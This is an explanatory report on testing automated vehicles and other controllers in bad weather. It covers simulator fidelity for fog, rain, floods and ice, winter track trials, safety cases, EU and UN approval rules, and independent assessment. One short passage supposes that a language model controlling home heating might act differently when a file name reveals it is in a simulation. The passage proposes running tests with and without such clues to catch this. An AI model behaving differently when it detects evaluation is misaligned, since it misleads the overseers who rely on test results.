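Here r is the distance to the object and α measures how strongly the fog weakens light. If visible light falls to 5% of its strength over 100 metres of fog, α is 0.03 per metre. Assuming the fog affects the laser as it affects visible light, an echo from 50 metres away loses 95% of its strength, and one from 100 metres loses 99.75%.

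Small errors in α matter more at longer distances. If a simulator's α is 10% too high, the echo is 16% too weak at 30 metres but 45% too weak at 100 metres. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that there is no established standard for simulating fog in lidar data, and that one existing model was designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber. Matching those measurements is weak evidence that a model will correctly simulate the echo from a pedestrian 100 metres away.

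Real fog is also patchy. *Fog-FWL* (2026) presents 12,000 simulated lidar frames with fog of varying density, including both the weakened echoes from objects and the echoes from the fog itself. If the same amount of fog lies between a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian's echo is equally weak whether the fog is spread evenly or gathered in one dense patch. But the dense patch also sends back a strong echo from one place, so the car might brake for the fog, and a test with uniform fog could miss this problem.

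The rain model in *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) fills the lidar's field of view with spherical drops and traces laser rays through them. Because a laser beam widens as it travels, the model traces several rays for each measured point, so a drop can block just part of the beam. Users set the rainfall rate and the number of drops in a given volume. Both settings matter because the same amount of water in drops of half the diameter makes eight times as many drops, which together block twice as much light. Even so, *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that physics-based models often oversimplify how lidar behaves in bad weather.

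Generative models can produce sensor data from a description. A case study in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) changed only the sentence about the weather in the captions for one motorway scene. Asking for rain reduced the share of valid lidar returns from 0.587 to 0.434, a drop of 26%, but asking for drizzle or a hurricane reduced it by only 18 to 19%. Because the reduction did not increase with the severity of the weather, a tester could use such a model to add variety, but not to find the rainfall rate at which a detector starts to fail.

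### Water on the road and grip

*RealWeather* (2026) presents a method for changing the weather in driving video. It reports that earlier simulation-based methods reproduce common patterns of rain and snow, but often reproduce poorly how weather interacts with the scene, such as splashes, drops on the windscreen and reflections on wet roads. Those details matter at a flooded dip, where a reflection can hide the water's edge. Even an image that looks realistic to people may be a poor test, because a detector may not respond to it as it would to real water.

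The simulator also has to calculate how the water affects the car. If it treats the flood as only a texture on the road, the simulated car will drive straight through water that would float a real one. A car that weighs 2 tonnes and has an underside of 8 square metres floats when the water is 25 centimetres above its underside, provided none has leaked in. At half that height, the water carries half the car's weight, so the tyres have only about half their grip.

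Ice needs an accurate friction value. With full braking, a car stops in v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road. From 40 mph, the distances are:

| Surface | True friction | Stopping distance | If the simulator's friction is 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.70 | 23 m | 22 m |
| Ice | 0.10 | 163 m | 109 m |

A vehicle model error that is harmless on dry asphalt can shorten the predicted stopping distance on ice by 54 metres. Engineers who check the model only on a dry track would not notice the error.

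### Checking a model against measurements

A tester can check a lidar rain model in stages:

1. Measure the rainfall and drop sizes in real storms, with targets at known distances from the lidar.
2. Simulate the same storms and targets, including some storms that nobody used to tune the model.
3. Compare the share of pulses that return, the strength of the echoes and the number of false ones.
4. Run the object detector on the real and simulated data and compare what it misses.
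5. Run the whole controller in matching real and simulated tests and compare its actions.

The last two stages matter because a model can match the average number of echoes but lose the few that came from a pedestrian. Many models have not been through all five stages. Li and colleagues used rain and fog effects to map where vehicle detectors fail. Earlier researchers had checked the rain by asking people to judge it, and the fog by measuring performance on real roads. The fog check is more relevant to a detector, which may react to details that people ignore.

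Some simulated data also omits the weather's effect on one of the sensors. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with three densities of fog, simulates the fog's effect on the camera and lidar but deliberately not on the radar. The paper recommends checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as the accuracy of the sensor data and the behaviour of the car. Even those did not necessarily show that an error in the sensor data had changed a test result. Of the 235 studies, 105 covered perception and 37 covered the car's own movement, which includes grip.

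### From the simulator to a real track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that measured how often simulated results recurred on a test track. The researchers simulated a self-driving car turning right as a pedestrian hesitated while crossing. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she paused. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

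The car violated the requirement in 2% of 1,294 simulated cases. The researchers chose seven cases, two of them unsafe in simulation, and ran them a total of 23 times at a test site in California with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform. Five of the eight runs of unsafe cases (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, including one collision. Fourteen of the 15 runs of safe cases (93.3%) were also safe on the track.

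Simulation was useful for choosing the tests, because seven cases drawn at random would have had an 87% chance of including no unsafe ones. But eight runs are too few to measure transfer precisely. Even if the runs were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91%.

Individual runs also varied a lot. In one case the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the distance in the first track run was 1.94 metres. In another case the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. A tester who runs each track case only once could easily get a misleading result.

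Eight people took half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day to do about 25 runs. At that rate, the 20,000 concrete scenarios for the flooded dip would take 800 days, even if the track could produce every storm on demand.

### The same test in four settings

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared full simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop testing, mixed reality and real driving using a small indoor car. Mixed reality inserts virtual obstacles into the real car's sensor data. The study tested a neural network that steered from camera images and a system with separate lidar detection, planning and control software.

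Both systems passed every run on the easiest course. The differences appeared on harder ones:

| System and course | Failures, real car | Full simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

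Full simulation gave false alarms in the first row and missed real failures in the other two. When the researchers gave the lidar system the obstacles' true positions, it passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, so its failures on the real car came from perception errors.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing corrected large errors in how the simulated car moved, such as left turns that were 45% tighter than the real car's. But the real car still received simulated sensor data, so the method did little to correct errors in perception.

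Mixed reality did best, but the experiment included few runs and did not test weather. The method may also work less well for weather. A virtual obstacle covers only a small part of the real view, whereas fog affects nearly everything in it, so adding fog would make most of the sensor data simulated.

### Artificial rain and real snow in Ohio

The US Department of Transportation funded some of the most detailed public tests of automated cars in bad weather. Neumeister and Pape (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, report tests of five production cars that could steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. The team created most of the weather on a closed track:

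- **Rain:** Nozzles sprayed 305 metres of road. At 45 mph, a car drove through the rain in 15 seconds.
- **Ice:** Staff kept each car at −9 °C for six hours, sprayed its sensors with water and left it for six more. The ice was about 6 millimetres thick and disabled the systems completely, so staff scraped it off gradually until they came back on.
- **Snow:** A snow gun blew artificial snow across the road, and staff spread snow from drifts over the lane markings.
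- **Low sun:** Drivers waited for evening and took a bend that faced the setting sun.

In heavy rain, all three cars tested sometimes lost track of the car ahead. Two recovered quickly, but the third turned off its cruise control and braked hard in all six runs. Neumeister and Pape describe this as failing safe. The same response would be less safe with another car close behind, which the tests did not include.

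Without the runs in good weather, a tester would probably have blamed the low sun for one car's lane crossings. The car crossed the lane markings in six of seven runs into the sun, but also in six of seven runs without glare. The sun's only clear effect was that the car issued a takeover request in two runs.

According to the report's summary, the cars did better when snow covered the lane markings completely than when it was patchy. The report's tables only partly support this. One car recognised the lane in four of seven runs under full snow and in one of nine under patchy snow, but it never stayed in its lane under full snow and did so in four of the nine patchy runs. Which condition was harder therefore depends on whether the car is required to recognise the lane or to stay in it. The testers also changed the car's starting position during the patchy runs.

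In a later project, Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, tested two vehicles in winter. One was a production car that relied mainly on cameras. The other was a prototype that found its position by matching lidar data to a detailed map. The table shows the number of successful runs out of seven:

| Task | Camera car | Lidar prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane on dry road | 7 | 7 |
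| Keep lane on ice | 7 | 7 |
| Keep lane on a ploughed strip | 7 | 7 |
| Keep lane in snow with tyre ruts | 0 | 6 |
| Change lane between ruts | 0 | 6 |
| Change lane from clear road into ruts | 0 | 7 |

The camera car's steering control did not engage when the road was rutted from the start, which left the driver in charge. When the car started on clear road, the control engaged, and the car then drifted off its path in all seven runs. The drift is more dangerous than the failure to engage, and a test with the same surface throughout would not have revealed it.

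The prototype failed when it lost track of its position. In one lane-keeping run, it was about 5 feet off its path, but its software calculated that it was more than 80 feet off.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Equip Automated Vehicles with Redundant Driving Automation System Components for Enhanced Safety* (2024) concludes that developers should consider lidar over cameras in winter. One vehicle of each kind is limited evidence for that conclusion. The prototype also followed a programmed path on a mapped track and drove through the ruts at only 15 mph.

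The results on ice also need careful interpretation. Boyapati and colleagues designed the tests to challenge perception, and in nearly all of them the cars drove too slowly to test the tyres' grip. The exception was a test in which the camera car approached a soft dummy car on ice at 25 mph and stopped in all seven runs. Seven passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 35% even if the runs were independent, and they may not have been, because they all took place on the same stretch of ice.

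### Weather halls and the ROADVIEW project

Halls with artificial weather let testers repeat the same storm. ROADVIEW, a European project, used one in Roding, Germany. According to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026), the hall can produce 120 millimetres of rain an hour, fog with visibility of about 7 metres, and darkness. The rain rate is high enough to reach the top of the 90% range for the 100-year one-hour rainfall at the flooded dip.

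The rain intensity set in a test hall may differ from the rain between a sensor and its target. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes a way to judge artificial rain along that path instead of by its nominal intensity. Suppose nozzles produce 120 millimetres an hour over only 20 of the 60 metres between a lidar and its target. If rain weakens the laser in proportion to its intensity, the effect is the same as 40 millimetres an hour over the whole distance. A test report that gave only the hall's setting would overstate the rain by a factor of three.

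ROADVIEW also developed software that removes false lidar echoes caused by rain, fog and snow. It improved the labelling of lidar points by about 5% and object detection by up to 2%. These modest gains are in perception only, and CCAM's summary does not include how often a complete vehicle made the wrong choice in bad weather. The project's most useful product for other testers may be its public dataset of over 22,000 samples from snowy conditions in Finland, which they can compare with simulated snow.

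### Waymo's winter programme

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares for winter. By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also practised losing traction on ice on closed courses, and simulated rarer events such as a once-in-100-year snowfall in New Orleans. Waymo said its software could tell snow, slush, ice and normal road apart, and that its cars slowed down and changed how they braked when they detected less grip.

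Using all three settings is sensible because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. But Waymo did not report failure rates, break down the miles by type of snow or compare its simulated and real results. It also did not say how many storms the miles came from or how many of those miles the software drove. Even 50,000 independent miles without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 17,000 miles. The upper limit on the failure rate for ice alone would be much higher.

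### Matching tests to settings

With several settings available, engineers have to decide where to run each test. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, extend their machine-readable template for operational design domains (ODDs) so that software can help. They add four attributes, each rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

- how well the setting protects people from danger during the test
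- how complex a test it can handle
- how accurately it reproduces the surroundings
- how closely the tested system matches the real product

Engineers fill in the template once to describe the test's requirements and once to describe what each setting offers. Software then compares the two, along with operational design domain (ODD) conditions such as the height of the sun.

Skoglund and colleagues tried this on a lorry that reverses automatically to a loading dock, where a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. The team judged that CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, could not reliably reproduce the glare that low sun causes in the camera. They therefore lowered CARLA's rating for the tested system from 2 to 1 whenever the sun was no more than 10 degrees high and between 116 and 136 degrees on the compass. The software then rejected CARLA for the low-sun test and accepted a scale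 model of the lorry with real hardware. CARLA could still have run tests with the sun in other positions.

This makes the reason for each choice visible, so an assessor can dispute it. But the software only applies ratings that engineers have chosen, and it would have assigned the glare test to CARLA if nobody had lowered the rating. The comparison also checks only whether a required number is at most the setting's number, which works for a maximum but not for a minimum. A track that never gets colder than 0 °C could therefore pass the check for a test at −15 °C. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that ranges with limits at both ends need more work.

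Some controllers might also act differently when they detect signs of a test. For example, a language model running a house's heating might choose different actions if a file name containing "simulation" revealed that no family was inside. A tester can check for this by running the same cold week with and without such clues.

### Too few days of winter

The method leaves out cost and scheduling, which can decide what gets tested in winter. In Ohio, Boyapati and colleagues tested the rutted snow and the ploughed lane on only three afternoons, the snow on 3 and 4 February and the lane on 4 and 19 February. The slush formed as the ruts melted in the warmth of the day, so the team could not produce more of it on demand.

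Suppose a developer fixes the camera car's drift in March and releases new software every six weeks. About eight versions will come out before the next February without being tested on rutted snow. The developer could test in the southern hemisphere in July, or spread stored snow on a cold track. It could also run each new version open-loop on the sensor recordings from the previous February, to check whether the software now recognises the lane.

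A simulator can provide closed-loop tests if the team collected the data for it during the winter, such as rut depth, the grip in and between the ruts, and camera recordings. With only two days of ruts, the team can tune the simulator with one day's measurements and check it against the other's.

Planning the order of the tests also makes better use of limited snow. The team can run the dry-road comparisons in October, rehearse the manoeuvres and agree which winter tests come first. On the first snowy afternoon, it can then start by testing the change from clear road to snow ruts, before the ruts melt.

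## Showing an assessor that the hard conditions were tested

A developer that has made good use of its few chances to test in snow still has to convince an assessor, who mostly sees documents rather than the tests. The assessor may work for a regulator, an insurer or a consultancy. A thousand reports of passed runs do not show that a car is safe in a flood unless someone explains why those runs support that conclusion.

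### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the flooded road, part of it might be:

- **Claim:** On roads of up to 40 mph, the car stops before water deeper than 5 centimetres whenever it can do so safely.
- **Evidence:** The car did this in all 480 simulated floods.
- **Argument:** The 480 floods cover the depths, speeds and light levels that cars will meet in this city, and the simulated sensors miss water about as often as real ones do.

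The claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate, for example if water is easier to detect in the simulator than on a real road. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a *defeater*, and a good safety case lists and answers each defeater. Sensor logs from San Antonio could have supported a claim that Waymo's car detects floodwater, but not a claim that it stops for it.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies this approach to autonomous products. It gives developers long lists of topics to address in the safety case, such as weather and ageing sensors, and requires them to justify most omissions. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe road tests, but it does require an independent assessment, and measurements after launch to check whether the claims still hold. For the flood claim, a developer might count how often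 its cars enter water deeper than 5 centimetres. The lists make it harder to forget a hazard, but a developer could still address every topic with a weak argument.

The newer ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025) also describes a safety case for automated driving. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published, which would include many of today's robotaxis.

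### What the EU asks for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving driverless vehicles in the EU. A vehicle must handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its operational design domain (ODD). Critical conditions include heavy rain and low sun that glares into cameras.

The regulation does not define "reasonably foreseeable", but it advises manufacturers not to limit the values in critical scenarios to those already in databases. So a manufacturer could not easily defend a test in shallow floodwater by saying that the city had never recorded a deeper flood.

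Manufacturers must show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with human drivers, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A good average cannot make up for a high failure rate in floods. The regulation suggests an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 14 months for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night.

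The regulation also settles some conflicts between objectives. A vehicle must put human life first and may not prioritize its passengers' lives over those of people outside. A manufacturer could not, for example, program a car to escape floodwater by swerving into a cyclist.

Another requirement is hard to meet on ice. When a vehicle cuts in at a relative speed of 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting it if they are more than 1.64 seconds apart, "independently of environmental conditions". That figure assumes the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.10 it can brake at only about 1 metre per second squared and would need almost 9 seconds. A manufacturer would have to exclude such ice from the ODD or use different values and document why they are safe.

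Authorities must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, such as keeping in lane and stopping for a blocked road. None of the listed scenarios specifies a flood, ice or low sun. The regulation requires tests in different environmental conditions within the ODD, and the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle is safe in conditions that nobody tested. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) later added rules for automated valet parking but did not change these requirements.

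*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Under this guidance, manufacturers run most of the tests, while the authority checks their evidence and chooses which tests to run or witness itself. The authority must do some physical testing but decides how much.

The evidence must cover every location in the ODD, but the authority does not have to test in each one. A company seeking approval for ten cities might submit flood evidence for all ten while the authority witnesses tests in only one. Adding an eleventh city would require amending the approval, possibly after more tests.

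### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The same requirements appear in UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that accept one another's approvals, and in Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which the United States, China and Canada supported.

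The rules rely more on management audits, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks, according to meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the January draft, describes a duty to define the ODD, including weather and lighting, but no numerical performance thresholds. The draft did not specify a water depth for flood tests, for example.

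A fixed depth would have been easy to prepare for and unsuitable for some vehicles. But without one, two authorities could judge the same flood evidence differently. Under the first of the two agreements, a manufacturer can sell a vehicle from one participating country in the others without further controls, so it has a reason to look for the least demanding authority. Shared guidance could reduce the differences, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as a possible adoption date for that guidance.

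Some gaps in the rules matter for bad weather. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials raised open questions in papers for an October 2026 meeting about what a vehicle must do after leaving its ODD, and suggested possible new requirements for when remote support fails to arrive. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that negotiators plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

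According to DGITM (2022), an earlier UN working group took the broader view that test scenarios should not be limited to foreseeable ones that a vehicle could avoid. The wider set would include floods in which no available action meets every requirement.

The American vote does not change US law, as Sidley explains. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. China has published its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

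### An evidence table

An assessor can find the weak points in a safety case more quickly if the developer puts the results for each regime in one table. This one is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented:

| Regime | Why foreseeable | Severity chosen | Runs | Conditions actually reached | Conflicts actually reached | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
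| Flooded 40 mph road at night | City flood records | Up to 82 mm of rain an hour | 600, simulated | 480 | 60 | 0 | 0.6% | Floods without rain |
| Ice on a bridge | Frost every winter | Friction down to 0.10 | 400, simulated | 300 | 0 | 3 | 2.6% | A vehicle close behind |
| Low sun on a wet road | The sun's path is known | Sun 0 to 10 degrees high, straight ahead | 40, on a track | 24, on 8 evenings | 4 | 0 | 31% | Speeds over 30 mph |
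| Flood with the mobile network down | Storms cut power to masts | None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | None | Everything |

A run reaches a conflict if no available action could have met every requirement. A run fails if the car broke a requirement it could have met or, in a conflict, did more harm than the best available action would have.

The limits are at 95% confidence. Each simulated run draws a new storm or frost at its real frequency within the regime, so the runs count as independent. Several track runs took place on the same evening, so the cautious limit for low sun counts only the eight evenings. The rule of three, 3/n, assumes no failures. With one, two or three failures, the 3 becomes 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8. The car failed three times in 300 runs on ice, so the limit there is 7.8/300, or 2.6%.

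Suppose the developer claims that the car fails in at most 1% of encounters with each regime. In the 60 flood runs with a conflict, the upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9%, which is too high to establish the claim for those runs, even though the flood result as a whole seems to support it. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 runs with a conflict and no failures. At the current proportions, that means 3,000 runs in total, or 50 hours of simulation.

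No vehicle followed the car in the ice tests, so braking never conflicted with avoiding a hit from behind. More runs of the same kind would lower the limit but wouldn't show how the car handles that conflict.

An assessor should also ask what happened in the 120 flood runs that never reached the water. If the car turned off earlier, leaving them out is reasonable. If the simulator crashed whenever the car drove into deep water, the missing runs may be the ones in which the car failed.

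The last row is useful because it records a regime that nobody has tested. A table that listed only completed tests would look better, but it would leave this row out.

The limits describe simulated floods and ice, so the table also needs a reference to the checks of the simulator against real measurements.

### Testing a restriction offered instead of competence

A developer may say that its car does not need to handle floods because the company will not operate it in them. This can be sensible, and it was Waymo's interim remedy after the San Antonio flood. But the restriction is then a safety function that can fail, so it needs its own tests.

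The service has to recognise a flood before its cars are in it. An operator can check this by replaying old storms and recording when each rule would have suspended the service. Suppose a city has had 300 thunderstorms in ten years, of which 40 flooded streets, and the operator needs 25 minutes to get its cars somewhere safe. These results are invented:

| Rule for suspending service | Floods with at least 25 minutes' warning | Floods with a later warning | Floods missed | Suspensions without a flood |
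|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official flood warning | 18 | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| Radar shows heavy rain | 30 | 7 | 3 | 90 |
| Any thunderstorm | 38 | 2 | 0 | 260 |

The radar rule would still leave cars on the road in 10 of the 40 floods. Suspending service for every thunderstorm would reduce this to two, but it would stop the service unnecessarily 26 times a year. Under either rule, the company needs some evidence of how a car behaves when it encounters floodwater.

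An average warning time would hide the floods that came with too little warning. If the radar rule gave an hour's warning for 30 floods, 10 minutes for seven and none for three, the average would be 47 minutes. That is nearly twice what the operator needs, yet a quarter of the floods would catch its cars. The operator should report the shortest warnings and the missed floods as well as the average.

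The car needs a similar test. The European Commission requires the car to recognise the limits of its ODD and anticipate when it will leave the ODD. The listed conditions include rain, snow, fog and light, but not standing water or ice. The list is not exhaustive, so an assessor can ask for tests of both. The tester would drive the car across each limit many times and measure how often it fails to react, how long it takes to react and how often it reacts to a harmless puddle.

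Some tests should begin with the car already in the conditions being tested, with a passenger on board and water on several nearby streets. Under the EU regulation, a car that reaches the edge of its ODD must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The result is called a *minimal risk condition*, defined as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car standing in rising water could arguably meet that definition.

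The earlier flooded dip shows why the test must continue after the car stops. In rain of 60 millimetres an hour, with the drain half blocked, the water rises 40 centimetres an hour. A car that stopped there at the start of the storm would be on a dry road. If help took 54 minutes to arrive, as the app estimated for the passenger in Atlanta, the car would be standing in 36 centimetres of water. The tester should therefore record:

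- how long the car takes to find a place and stop
- whether it stops clear of moving traffic
- the greatest water depth there before help arrives
- whether passengers can get out safely

Safely stopping one car with an operator free to help does not show that a company can safely stop its whole fleet, because the test does not reveal how long cars would wait for help. Suppose 60 cars stop at once and ten remote operators each need six minutes per car. The last car is clear after 36 minutes. If the storm raises the time per car to 18 minutes, the last car is clear after 108 minutes.

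The EU regulation addresses part of this problem. Tests must confirm that the car does not disrupt traffic by stopping too often, and authorities must check cases such as a missing remote operator. But the approval covers a vehicle type, not one company's staffing. Ciuffo and colleagues note that local transport authorities may ask an operator to demonstrate that the whole service is safe. A city could ask for a simulated storm or a drill, and measure the longest wait, the number of blocked lanes and the delay to a fire engine.

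Some controllers cannot simply stop. A heating controller that switches itself off at −15 °C needs a backup, such as an electric heater, and the tester has to check that the backup starts in the same cold and that the power supply can run it in every house at once.

### Tests that the developer has not seen

Because developers can prepare for known scenarios, O'Malley proposed a second set that they cannot anticipate. This *held-out* set works only if the developer freezes the software before the assessor draws new values for rainfall, depth and traffic. DGITM also mentions random selection as a way to choose concrete tests.

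Suppose the car passes 196 of 200 known scenarios but only 176 of 200 held-out ones of similar difficulty. The 98% pass rate partly reflects preparation for the known scenarios, so the 88% rate better indicates how the car will handle new floods. The assessor should hold out whole storms and streets, because another run on the same street with slightly different traffic is hardly a new test.

A held-out set becomes less useful each time the developer uses a failure to fix the software, because that scenario is then known. The assessor can slow this by revealing the regime and the broken requirement but not the exact values, although engineers may need those values to find the fault. An assessor who shares them has to replace the scenario.

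The EU regulation requires the authority to define the combinations of test parameters, whereas Ciuffo and colleagues describe this step as "agreeing on" their selection. The difference matters because a developer who agrees on the combinations before freezing the software can prepare for those exact tests.

### Regimes that someone else has chosen

Held-out tests won't cover flooding if nobody listed it as a condition to test. In the EU, manufacturers set the ODD themselves and generate most of the scenarios. A manufacturer that overlooks blocked drains when designing the car will probably overlook them when designing the tests.

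The broad scenario lists that DGITM wants from regulators can reveal such gaps. If a manufacturer has ignored a family of scenarios that its ODD includes, the assessor has grounds to suspect that the manufacturer has not considered everything foreseeable. DGITM calls the hardest cases in a family the *severity envelope*, and handling them safely is supposed to guarantee that the car can handle the easier ones. The assessor should still test a sample of the easier cases, because a car that stops for 50 centimetres of water might drive into water 20 centimetres deep.

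Outsiders find additional cases. At a seminar DGITM held in September 2024, officials and technical organisations thought of scenarios that went beyond existing lists. For floods, an independent team could start with fire brigade callouts, drainage complaints and newspaper reports.

Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many regimes both have missed. Suppose the developer lists 40 regimes, an independent team lists 30, and 24 appear on both. The independent team found 60% of the developer's regimes. If it found the same share of all regimes, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 between them, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because two teams of engineers tend to overlook the same obscure conditions.

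### When evidence expires

Evidence can become out of date without anyone making a mistake in the original test. A safety case should therefore state in advance which changes require new tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New sensor or perception software | The full range of every regime that affects sensing |
| New priorities between requirements | Scenarios in which objectives conflict |
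| New city or type of road | The choice of regimes and severity, then the affected tests |
| New rainfall estimates or a record storm | Conditions up to the new limit |
| An incident in any city | That regime, with the conditions of the incident |

The EU regulation contains some of these triggers. Manufacturers must notify the authority when they change parts of the sensing system, and they must report cases of a vehicle operating outside its ODD within one month. The approval also has to change when manufacturers add locations. But the regulation does not list a changing climate as a trigger, although a city that is already approved can become wetter.

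The company could use the earlier rainfall curve to set a threshold for extending its tests. It tested up to 82 millimetres an hour because it accepted a 5% chance of heavier rain in ten years. If every storm became 10% wetter, that chance would rise to about 8%. The company could commit to extending its tests whenever updated estimates put the chance above, say, 6%.

Repeating every test after every software update would be slow, and a small change to the passenger app should not require a new winter trial. But it is hard to decide which changes are small. A change to how the car brakes for potholes might affect how it reacts to water, so rerunning a random sample of old flood tests is a useful check even when the developer expects no effect.

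### Confidential evidence

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Detailed logs can reveal trade secrets and show people's faces, and held-out tests become useless once they are public. But an outsider who sees only "the car passed our flood tests" cannot check the severity of the tests, the missing runs or the conflicts.

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer gives the authority a formal set of documents but keeps its confidential analysis, which inspectors can examine, for example at the company's offices. The manufacturer must keep this material for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

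An independent auditor could use such access to check the evidence table and then publish it without the underlying logs. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full test list before the first run. The fingerprint would not reveal the tests, but it would change if any test were removed, so the auditor could tell if the developer later dropped one that the controller failed.

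The assessor's access has to cover suppliers too. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a British paper on approving driving systems separately from their vehicles lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. An assessor may need the supplier's sensor data to tell whether the car failed to detect water or detected it and drove through anyway.

### Cost and independence

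Developers argue that more assessment takes time and money that they could spend on making the car safer. Track tests are slow, real storms are rare, and separate demands from every city would multiply the work. The UN agency behind the new global rules made a related point, saying that preventing fragmented national approaches would give manufacturers clarity (UN News, 2026). If the cars are safer than human drivers, a long delay could also lead to avoidable deaths.

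Critics object that a developer can set the ODD, choose the scenarios, run most of the tests and pay the assessor. An assessor who depends on the company for future work may be reluctant to ask for another winter of testing. Internal reviewers often understand the system better than outsiders do, but they share the company's deadlines and assumptions. UL 4600 requires assessors to be independent but not to come from an outside firm, and the EU regulation requires periodic independent internal audits of the manufacturer's processes.

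Cost is a stronger reason not to repeat physical tests than not to re-run simulations. If 5% of the passes in a developer's records were wrong, an assessor who re-ran 59 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong pass. This would take about an hour at a minute per run. The assessor would need a simulator they trust, because re-running a test in a faulty one would reproduce the same wrong result.

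Repeating a sample of the developer's runs can reveal false passes but not conditions that nobody tested. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on choosing conditions than on repeating runs. For example, by studying the fire brigade's flood records for a few days, an assessor could learn to add a blocked drain to the tests, which re-running all 600 existing flood tests would not reveal.
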